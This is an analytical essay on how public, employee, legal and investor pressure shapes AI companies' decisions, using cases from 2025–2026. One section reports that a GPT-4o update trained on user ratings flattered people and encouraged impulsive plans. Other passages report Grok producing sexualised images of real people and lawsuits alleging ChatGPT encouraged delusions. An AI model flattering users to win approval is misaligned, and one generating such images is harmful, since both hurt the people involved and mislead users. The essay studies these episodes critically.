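Exit and voice work best together. If customers leave silently, managers see the loss but may not know why it happened. Managers can learn the reason from complaints, but they can't tell how many of the complainers would really leave. Hirschman also noticed that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so a company can lose the people most likely to tell it what is wrong. Customers who feel attached to a product tend to argue before they leave, which gives the company time to reconsider.

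Once complaints or cancellations show up in a company's figures, its managers have to estimate what it will cost to ignore them. They have a financial reason to concede when

**C < (N × V) + R**

C is the cost of the concession. N is the number of customers who will leave if the company refuses but stay if it concedes, and V is the future profit from each of them. R is any other damage from refusing, such as putting off new customers or recruits.

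Suppose a chatbot company removes an old model that some subscribers love. Its managers expect that if they don't bring it back, 100,000 people will cancel, each taking away $100 in profit, and bad publicity will cost another $2 million. Refusing would therefore cost $12 million. Running the old model for another year would cost $4 million, so the company restores it.

Now suppose the same 100,000 people want the company to drop a military contract that will earn it $60 million in profit. Refusing their demand still costs $12 million, so the company keeps the contract, and it would take more than 580,000 departures to change that. But if lawyers could rewrite the contract for $1 million and keep 70,000 of the angry subscribers, the company would save $7 million. Users should therefore find it easier to change the terms on which a company does something than to stop the company from doing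 it.

The rule leaves out what executives think is right. It also depends on N, which nobody knows in advance because many people who threaten to leave never do.

### When boycotts work

In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), Brayden King, a management professor at Northwestern University, studied boycotts of large American companies that five national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Accounts differ on how many companies gave in. NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*, which quotes King's business school, gives 53 of 144 firms, or 37%. Scholars Strategy Network's profile *Brayden King* gives 25% for the same paper. King's *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011) reports that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession, which fits either figure. The share for all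 boycotts is probably lower, since newspapers ignore most weak ones.

Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of media attention, and attention had a larger effect on companies whose reputation had recently declined. An earlier fall in sales made no significant difference. King concluded that boycotts work mainly by damaging reputations. In the rule above, R usually matters more than N × V.

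King's later research measured some of that damage. Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) reports that a target's share price fell by an average of 0.5% after a boycott began, and by another 0.7% for each day of national coverage. Admired companies got 4.4 times as much coverage as those absent from *Fortune* magazine's reputation ranking. King advised admired companies to concede early, before the attention overwhelmed them.

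Boycotts hurt sales less than activists hope. In Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*, King explains that shoppers buy out of habit and that boycotters are often not customers in the first place, as when animal-rights campaigners boycott KFC. In Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?*, King describes consumers as having "an empowered voice but weak behavioral will".

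Companies can also respond to a boycott with good publicity, which is easier than conceding. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, examined 221 boycotts from the same years and found that the targets began to publicise more of their good works, such as gifts to charity. They did so most when the boycott got heavy media coverage or when they had a good reputation to protect. Such publicity can dilute bad news while the policy that caused it stays the same.

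These findings need care when applied to AI. Journalists may write more about boycotts that already look likely to succeed, so coverage may be partly a sign of success rather than its cause. The boycotts studied also predate smartphones, and by 2017 boycotts had become so common that King wondered whether companies might do better to wait for the public to move on. Switching chatbots is easier than giving up a familiar shop or car maker, so customers who leave may have more influence on AI companies. On the other hand, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares during the disputes described below, so their executives did not face the daily embarrassment of a falling share price.

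### OpenAI brings back GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed its older model GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Its leaders seem to have assumed that people would prefer the more capable model, but many did not, and some had grown attached to GPT-4o. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers, after what The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes as hard pushback from users.

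OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work, particularly creative work, to the new model, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. Before the launch, the company knew how well GPT-5 did on tests but had less idea how much people would miss GPT-4o's style, which it learned by removing the model.

The concession required little of OpenAI, which already had the model and restored access only for paying customers. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. According to OpenAI, business customers who had built the model into their own versions of ChatGPT could use it there until 3 April.

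OpenAI justified the retirement by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. For a service with hundreds of millions of users, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. If the figure covers all users, it also understates demand, because those on the free plan could not choose the model. But six months had passed since the August protests, and most of the protesters had presumably switched to other models or left.

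The protest had a more lasting effect on later models. OpenAI says the feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had a friendlier personality and let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic they sounded. Users could not keep the product they liked, but they persuaded OpenAI to copy some of its qualities. OpenAI had a commercial reason to do this anyway, so the protest probably affected the timing and details more than the general direction.

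### The update that flattered its users

GPT-4o had already caused OpenAI trouble in April 2025, when the company rolled out an update on the 24th and 25th that made the model flatter people and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

OpenAI improves its models partly through reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more common. For this update, the company added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. People tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new score, together with other changes, weakened the influence of the main score, which had been keeping flattery in check.

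Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good. The company also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people on the existing version. The results suggested that users liked it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Managers gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' misgivings and shipped the update.

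By Sunday 27 April, the launch was clearly a mistake. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It wrote that launching had been "the wrong call", that testers had noticed something its measurements didn't show, and that it was responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly. It promised to block future launches over bad behaviour even when user tests looked good.

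Companies have rarely chosen so openly between users' reactions and insiders' judgement, and in this case the insiders were right. A person who enjoys a flattering answer may give it a thumbs-up without noticing that it's bad advice, but a tester who has spent weeks with many versions of a model can notice that it has got worse. Flattery may also do harm slowly, long after the user has rated the answer.

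However, the testers' warning was vague. None of them had flagged flattery during hands-on testing, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. A company that stopped a launch whenever somebody felt uneasy would release very little, so the testers being right once doesn't show how much weight their unease deserves.

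Users also helped correct the problem. After the launch, OpenAI spent two days monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and reversed course almost as quickly as Meta had with Galactica. People who had approved of single answers in a test reacted differently when they could compare their conversations in public and see that the model praised everyone. The thumbs-up button had measured what users enjoyed, while the later complaints were closer to a judgement about what a chatbot should do. A company can learn from both, but it will make mistakes if it treats them as the same thing.

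### The dispute over military use

Customers and staff opposed the US government in a larger dispute in early 2026. Anthropic was the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks. Its contracts did not allow the military to use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human. In January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to require "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept those terms.

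Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, argued that current AI is too unreliable to control weapons by itself. He also noted that officials can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine these into a picture of anyone's life. A ban on illegal surveillance would therefore still allow a good deal of surveillance. The Pentagon had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, use emergency powers to make Anthropic comply, and name the company a "supply chain risk", a label that Amodei said the government had never applied to an American company.

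On 27 February Hegseth announced that the department would apply the label. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that it would go to court and that no amount of "intimidation or punishment" would change its position.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI as replacing Anthropic on a deal worth up to $200 million. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the company, like Anthropic, forbids mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI planned to enforce these limits by running the models on its own cloud systems, with its own safeguards and staff involved. But the contract allowed "all lawful purposes", and it barred the models from independently controlling weapons only where law or policy already required human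 control. Critics doubted that these terms would prevent the uses Anthropic had refused to allow.

Staff at OpenAI and Google had meanwhile begun signing an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked their leaders to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on 27 February, and Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* soon reported over 450, nearly 400 of them from Google. By 10 March there were almost 900, according to Fortune (2026), and Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, had left over the controversy.

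Users reacted even faster. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates from Sensor Tower, which tracks mobile apps. On Saturday 28 February, 295% more Americans deleted the ChatGPT app than the day before, and one-star reviews rose by 775%. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store that day. 2 March was the first day on which more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT.

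These percentages make the revolt look bigger than it was. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still about 60 times as large as Claude's, and its daily US users were only 2% below the previous week. Deleting an app also doesn't cancel a subscription. Claude had already been gaining before the dispute. It rose from 124th in Apple's store on 28 January to the twenties by 22 February, after Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials mocking OpenAI's plans for advertising. The refusal probably explains most of Claude's final jump to first place, but not the much longer climb before that.

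### What OpenAI changed

On 2 March, three days after making the deal, OpenAI announced changes to it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked a senior Pentagon official to rework the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The new language banned deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought commercially. The original contract had mentioned only private information, so it would not have covered location records and browsing histories bought from data brokers. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Altman told staff that the company shouldn't have rushed and that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy".

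This was a real concession, because it dealt with the kind of surveillance that Amodei had said the law allowed, but it had limits. Tech Policy Press questioned how a ban on "deliberate" surveillance would apply to Americans whose records happen to be in a large dataset. OpenAI kept the contract, and the new clauses didn't tighten the rules on weapons. A Pentagon official told Axios that the changes showed the quarrel had never been about mass surveillance, which suggests that the department gave up little by accepting them. If so, OpenAI also gave up little, and the rule predicts that a company will readily make such a concession.

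It is harder to tell whether employees or users won the concession. The Decoder credits both the employees who questioned the deal and the users who cancelled their accounts. Altman sent his message first to staff, who are much harder to replace than a single subscriber. Some insiders had their own objections. TechRadar quotes Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, saying that the original language had left "legitimate questions unanswered". Users alone might have won less, but their departures drew press coverage, and King's research suggests that such coverage influences companies more than lost sales do. This fits the timing, since OpenAI gave way when use of ChatGPT had barely fallen.

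Google received the same letter from its staff, but its users did not revolt in a similar way. By May it had its own Pentagon deal, and Fortune (2026) reported that employee opposition had not gone much further than another letter. Google may have had other reasons to be less responsive, and its dispute came later, when journalists and the public had already heard the arguments.

### Public approval against government power

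Public sympathy did not protect Anthropic from the Pentagon. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive confirmed that the company had received formal notice of the designation on 4 March. Two days later, the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days.

Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief that the government had made two designations under different laws, so the company had to challenge them in two courts. It won in one and lost in the other.

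| | Under defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Under the 2018 supply-chain security law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Northern California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
| First ruling | 26 March: judge blocks it temporarily | 8 April: judges leave it in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
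| Next step | Government expected to appeal | 13 October: Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin decided that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights by punishing a critic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Lin doubted the Pentagon feared sabotage, because it kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation. The Washington judges focused on whether the Pentagon had enough evidence of a security risk under the 2018 law, and the majority found "ample support" for its view.

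Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to hear the case. The ruling still stood then, nearly nine months after users had sent Claude to the top of the app store.

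Public approval and government power had pulled the companies in opposite directions. By refusing, Anthropic gained users but lost its military business. OpenAI took that business under its first contract, lost goodwill, and spent the weekend trying to regain some of it.

The refusal itself is weak evidence that public opinion guides Anthropic. Its leaders had set their limits before the wave of support, and they cited their models' reliability and civil liberties as reasons. They may have expected many people to agree, but they could not have counted on enough new subscribers to make up for a government ban. Anthropic was also conciliatory on everything except its two limits. Amodei apologised for the tone of a leaked message to staff and offered the military continued use of Claude at nominal cost while it found a replacement. The episode is better evidence that leaders sometimes accept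 a large loss for something they believe in, which the inequality leaves out.

### Business customers and reluctant users

Ordinary users may have less influence as AI companies sell more to businesses. Anthropic said in 2025 that businesses brought in about 80% of its revenue. OpenAI relies much more on consumers, but its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that businesses already brought in about 40% of its revenue and would probably bring in nearly half by the end of the year.

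A bank that has built a model into its software has to test a replacement and retrain its staff before it can switch, so bad press about its supplier will rarely make it leave. Each business customer is worth far more than a subscriber and so has more influence, but it uses that influence to get what it needs as a business. The Pentagon, for example, was a business customer, and it demanded fewer restrictions.

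Businesses that buy AI can still pass public pressure on to their suppliers when their own customers can see what they use, as supermarkets and fast-food chains did with genetically modified crops. For example, a children's publisher might drop an AI supplier that its readers' parents disliked.

Selling to businesses also exposes a company to government pressure in a way that selling to households doesn't. Hegseth implied that firms working with the military would have to stop doing business with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that the law covered only those firms' work on military contracts, and the department interpreted it the same way in its formal letter. If Hegseth's broader restriction had taken effect, large corporate customers with military contracts would have had to choose between Claude and the Pentagon, whatever the public thought of either.

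Chatbot use has grown even among people who dislike AI, which is another reason to doubt that bad polls lead to lost customers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week in the spring of 2025, and the company reported more than 900 million in February 2026. In the United States, about half of adults use chatbots, but only 9% of adults feel more excited than concerned about AI. Even if all of that 9% used chatbots, more than four in five American users would still be at least as concerned about AI as excited.

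Reluctant users may keep paying for years, but they may also leave quickly when a company they like better offers an equally useful product. AI companies are making switching easier. Lee notes that Claude had recently added a way to import the memories another chatbot keeps about its user, which removed one of the main nuisances of changing services. Households could therefore gain influence over OpenAI even as their share of its revenue shrinks.

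Customers can't easily slow AI down by switching companies. Someone who leaves ChatGPT for Claude moves their money from OpenAI to another company that is training more powerful models. Switching can reward a company for refusing a contract or making a safer product, but it doesn't reduce the industry's total revenue. Customers who want the whole industry to slow down would have to give up chatbots altogether, and the half of American adults who don't use chatbots have no subscription to cancel. Non-users' leverage comes from the things AI companies need from people who aren't customers, such as land, electricity and favourable laws.

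## How opposition works through building permits, law and investors

A county board can refuse permission for a data centre, a state attorney general can challenge a company's reorganisation, and investors can decline to buy the company's shares. Members of the public can try to influence all three, even if they have never used a chatbot.

The same amount of public anger should do more to stop a building than to pass a law, because inaction favors whoever opposes a change. A company can't build until it gets a permit, which suits its opponents, but it can carry on as before until a safety law the public wants is passed.

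### How residents delay a data centre

Training and running the largest models takes hundreds of thousands of chips, and a single data centre full of them can use as much electricity as a city. A developer usually begins by securing land and asking the local utility for a connection. If zoning rules reserve the land for farms or houses, elected officials have to hold a public hearing, where residents can speak, before voting on whether to change the rules. Several hundred angry residents at a hearing are a political risk for a councillor who won office by a few hundred votes. If the council approves the project anyway, residents can sue over procedural mistakes, collect signatures for a referendum, or campaign for a moratorium on all such projects. Where the zoning already allows data centres, officials can't easily refuse one that meets the rules, so opponents have tried to change the zoning.

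While this goes on, the AI company has less computing power than it planned. It can delay training a model, limit how much customers use the existing ones, or pay more to rent chips elsewhere. Anthropic seems to have little spare computing power. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company admits to having underestimated its computing needs in the past. Yang (2026), summarising CNBC's reporting for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, says that would-be investors repeatedly asked Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, how slower data-centre construction might affect the business.

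Most complaints concern local effects. Fortune (2026) quotes a resident, Lorraine McAvoy, who expected "the consumers of the utility", not the developer, to pay for improving the grid. Other people object to noise, water use or the loss of farmland. Someone could hold all these objections and still approve of AI, and making AI models safer would not address any of them. Dislike of AI probably does bring more people to meetings, since neighbours have less patience with a building whose purpose they distrust.

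### How much building the opponents have stopped

The most widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the AI security firm 10a Labs. Its first count, described in Inside Climate News' *Report Highlights Community Pushback Stalling $64 Billion in Data Center Development Nationwide*, covered $64 billion of American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed. In 2025 the total reached 48 projects, worth at least $156 billion, according to Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE*. Its *Q1 2026* lists at least 75 more, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. Fortune reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the same quarter.

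Some coverage makes this sound more final than it is. The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* leaves the word "delayed" out of its headline, though a delayed data centre may open only a few months late. In the tracker's first count, $18 billion of the $64 billion was blocked and the other $46 billion was delayed. The dollar values are also on the high side, because developers tend to announce everything they hope to spend on a site over a decade. Some apply in several places when they intend to build in only one, so a refusal in one county may not reduce computing power at all. Projects also fail for lack of electricity, money or a tenant, and developers then have little reason to correct protesters who take the credit.

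Total construction is much larger than what opponents have stopped. Early in 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion or so that year, mostly on AI infrastructure. As of 30 June, Anthropic alone had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). That is about twice the value of everything that opponents blocked or delayed in 2025. These sums cover different periods and countries, so they can't be used to calculate the share of construction lost. But given their size, local opposition has probably stopped no more than a modest part of the industry's growth so far.

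What happened after some well-known refusals also suggests that opponents often move a data centre, or change its design, without preventing it:

- In October 2025 Microsoft dropped a plan for Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected. It kept building in nearby Mount Pleasant, where officials approved 15 more data-centre buildings three months later.
- In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a project that would have used the city's water. The developer switched to a design that needed far less water, stayed outside the city limits, and had state approval for its electricity supply by December.

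The second case is a real gain for Tucson, which was worried about water. It did little for anyone who wanted less AI.

But moving elsewhere gets harder as opposition spreads. By March 2026, opposition groups existed in 49 states. Data Center Watch counted more than 300 state bills on data centres in the first six weeks of the year and proposals for statewide moratoriums in 14 states. Maine came within one House vote of becoming the first state to ban data centres. Yang reports that on the same day in August, Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, signed an order setting strict standards for data centres, and Byron Donalds, who had proposed limits on them in Florida, won that state's Republican primary for governor.

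On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and went against the industry in nearly all of them, with its only win in Harwood, North Dakota. These votes took place where opponents were already organised enough to force them, so they are a poor guide to how the average town would vote. They are still bad news for developers, because councillors in other towns can see the results and may become more reluctant to approve projects.

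Local opposition affects Anthropic indirectly. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, because other companies own the buildings it uses. A hostile county delays Anthropic's landlord, and Anthropic can spread that risk by signing with several landlords. In a nationwide shortage, though, every landlord would have less to rent out and would charge more. Local opposition could then slow all the AI companies together, which customers can't do by switching between chatbots.

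### What the companies offered

In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the full cost of serving its data centres, to put back more water than they use and to stop asking for local property-tax breaks. OpenAI made a similar promise about energy that month, and Anthropic offered in February to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need. In March, seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a pledge at the White House to protect households from higher bills.

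The rule from the last section explains why the companies made these concessions so readily. Electricity is a small part of the cost of a data centre full of AI chips, while a year's delay leaves the owner with no income from the site, so paying more for power costs less than waiting. The companies also had other reasons, since utilities and state regulators were already writing special tariffs for very large customers, and President Trump wanted to be able to tell voters that their bills wouldn't rise.

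The offers do not seem to have won people over. Voters across the country rejected data centres eight months after the White House pledge. Perhaps they had never heard of the pledge, doubted it because no court could enforce it, or wanted something else more than cheap power.

### How often laws follow public opinion

Residents can stop a data centre by getting a single permit refused, while an AI safety law needs a majority in two chambers and a signature. The effect of public support for such a law therefore depends partly on how often governments do what the public wants.

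In the classic attempt to measure this, *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro compared several hundred shifts in American opinion between 1935 and 1979 with what governments did afterwards. When policy changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, only modestly more than the half or so expected if policy ignored the public entirely. The match was closer when the shift in opinion was large and lasting, and when the issue was prominent.

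Paul Burstein's review of 30 studies, *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003), reached a similar conclusion. Opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the tests, and the effect was stronger on issues that mattered more to the public. Three years later Burstein argued that such estimates were too high, because researchers can study only issues that pollsters have asked about, and pollsters mostly ask about issues that people already care about. Legislatures also settle thousands of obscure questions on which the public often has no opinion.

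*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, examines how 1,779 policy changes proposed from 1981 to 2002 related to the wishes of middle-income people, the affluent and organised interest groups. Once Gilens and Page allowed for what the affluent and the interest groups wanted, the wishes of middle-income people made almost no difference to whether a change happened. Even when 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

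Critics pointed out that the affluent and the middle class wanted the same thing on about nine in ten of these proposals. When they disagreed, the affluent got their way only slightly more than half the time. So ordinary people often got what they wanted, although it is hard to tell whether their opinions were the cause. The finding that most proposed changes fail, even popular ones, is less disputed and matters more for AI. Americans who want independent safety standards are asking for a change, so they will probably fail even before any company lobbies.

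Gilens and Page's contrast between the public and the elite also fits AI badly, because the elite is divided. Some of the richest people in the industry want regulation, and others are spending heavily to prevent it. When insiders disagree in public, legislators who want to side with voters can quote experts who support their position.

An issue's salience to voters may matter more than any of this. Few Americans base their vote in national elections on AI, so a member of Congress can safely ignore the polls, but a county commissioner can't ignore a hall full of people who will vote on nothing else. The research would therefore predict weak national laws on AI and strong local rules on data centres, which is roughly the pattern of 2026.

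The difficulty of changing the law can also protect the public. In 2025 much of the industry wanted Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. Few voters had heard of it, and the opposition came mostly from state officials in both parties who wanted to keep their powers. But the companies were asking for a change, which their opponents only had to block. In December President Trump instead ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which didn't require a vote.

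Governments also ask the public for its views. A 2025 study of official consultations on AI in the United States, Australia and Colombia found that only a tiny fraction of each population took part, and that officials did little to show that the answers had influenced them. The people who respond to government consultations are mostly companies, campaigners and academics, so an official who ignores their comments may not be ignoring the public. Consultations are therefore a poor substitute for a vote, and AI companies have little reason to fear them.

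### OpenAI keeps its nonprofit in charge

State attorneys general can act without waiting for a legislature. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which later set up and controlled a company to raise money from investors. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn this company into a public benefit corporation, a business that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit would get shares in the new corporation and give up control.

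Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival, was already suing to prevent the change. In April 2025 former employees, Nobel laureates and law professors asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop it, and dozens of California charities made similar requests. On 5 May OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control after all, because it had heard from civic leaders and held discussions with the two attorneys general.

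The attorneys general probably mattered more. California's supervises charities' assets in the state, and Delaware's has similar powers over nonprofits incorporated there, so either could have taken OpenAI to court. SoftBank, OpenAI's largest new investor, could cut a $40 billion funding round to $20 billion if the company had not reorganised by the end of the year. A long lawsuit could therefore have cost OpenAI $20 billion even if it won, which no petition could have done on its own.

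The campaigners may still have had some influence, because attorneys general choose their cases. California's attorney general is elected and had to decide whether to spend staff time on a fight with one of the state's most valuable companies. The letters supplied legal arguments and made it awkward to do nothing. But the people who wrote them were specialists, several of whom had been insiders, and the general public took little part.

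OpenAI also conceded only in part. When the reorganisation was completed in October 2025, the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the corporation's directors, and the attorneys general secured a safety committee that can stop a release. But OpenAI got the ordinary shares and unlimited investor returns it had wanted, and nearly the same people sat on both boards.

### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owned X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The victims and many others were furious, but Musk at first responded with jokes.

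On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image feature to paying subscribers, which the British government called insulting. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days. On 12 January Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation that could end in a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. California's attorney general opened another on 14 January. That evening X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, whether or not the user paid.

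The public outcry and the legal threats came so close together that the timing doesn't show which one led X to make concessions. X said it would also stop users from generating new images of real people in underwear or bikinis, but only in places where such images are illegal. That limit suggests X was responding to the legal threats, since general disgust would have given it no reason to vary the rule by country. Public anger still explains why officials acted so quickly, since regulators rarely open an investigation within two weeks of a problem and governments had seldom blocked a chatbot before. Journalists kept finding ways around the new limits for weeks afterwards, but by then most of the public had moved on.

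### Lawsuits over ChatGPT and the federal inquiry

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

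Some of those protections followed earlier pressure of the same kind. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. The lawsuit made the story front-page news, so the company faced a legal claim and a public scandal on the same day. About a week later it announced parental controls. OpenAI said it had already been working on such features, which may well be true, but companies often have a useful feature in development for a long time before a crisis makes it urgent.

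The 2026 suits have not yet forced any change. If they succeed, they could do more than public outrage, because a court order stays in force after news coverage fades. Elected attorneys general also have a personal stake in cases about children, which are among the few AI issues that voters of both parties follow.

The federal inquiry is harder to attribute to the public. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, confirmed in October that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and privacy. Most Americans would presumably want these investigated. But the administration was already in court with Anthropic over military use of its model, and Anthropic thinks it may face enforcement that similar rivals do not. An investigation can serve voters, a president or both, and the company has to hand over the documents whichever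 it serves.

### Money in elections

AI companies and their critics have also tried to influence who gets elected. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped to start Leading the Future, a group that supports candidates who favour light national rules on AI. It had raised about $125 million by the end of the year. Meta set up its own groups for state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Both sides relied on industry money, and the side with more of it held the position that fewer voters support.

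The primaries of March 2026 gave neither side a clear win. In Illinois's Democratic primaries for the U.S. House, Leading the Future backed Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. In North Carolina, a group funded through Public First Action spent more than $1 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat a challenger. Donors like to back likely winners, so even a long list of victories would not prove that the money worked.

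Many of Leading the Future's adverts were about immigration or Trump and didn't mention AI. Its strategists presumably knew that calling for lighter AI regulation would not win votes. Such adverts can still influence lawmakers without changing voters' minds about AI, because a politician may decide that a safety bill isn't worth facing a million dollars of hostile advertising. Campaign money had less scope to work this way on the data centre ballot measures, because voters decided those directly.

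### Protests and share prices

Investors can dislike a protest for purely financial reasons, since it may mean fewer customers, stricter rules or distracted managers. In *Social Movements as Extra-institutional Entrepreneurs* (2007), Brayden King, whose work on boycotts the last section described, and the sociologist Sarah Soule studied protests against American companies between 1962 and 1990. They compared each company's share price with the price expected from the rest of the market's movements. A protest typically reduced the price by 0.4% to 1%. The fall was larger when the protest concerned workers or consumers and when newspapers gave it more space.

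According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), Anthropic was one of three American companies that might go public in 2026 at a value above $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, a fall of 0.4% to 1% would be $4 billion to $10 billion, enough to concern a finance chief. But King and Soule also found that protests did less damage to companies that had already received a lot of press coverage, presumably because investors had other information to go on. AI companies are in the news every day, so investors would learn very little from another march outside their offices.

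For a falling share price to matter, it also has to worry someone who can change the decision. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which the seven co-founders jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can generally choose a majority of the board. Other shareholders who object to a decision can sell their shares, which Hirschman calls exit, but they have little voice because they can't outvote the people who made it.

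Like the company OpenAI formed, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct". This gives them a legal defence if they put the public ahead of profit. But the public can't force them to do so, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty.

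Anthropic doesn't need to please new investors right now. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. But it has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. If its revenue grew more slowly than planned, it would have to raise more money, and investors who feared a public backlash could then demand a higher return or refuse to invest.

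### What Anthropic tells investors about backlash

Before a company can sell shares to the public, it must publish a prospectus that describes the business and its main risks. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed one with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. CNBC had reported in August that the company would name public hostility to AI and data centres as a key risk. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* contrasts this with the prospectus that SpaceX, by then the owner of xAI, had published earlier in the year. SpaceX said that Grok's images might cause "reputational damage" or "user or advertiser backlash", but did not discuss opposition to AI in general.

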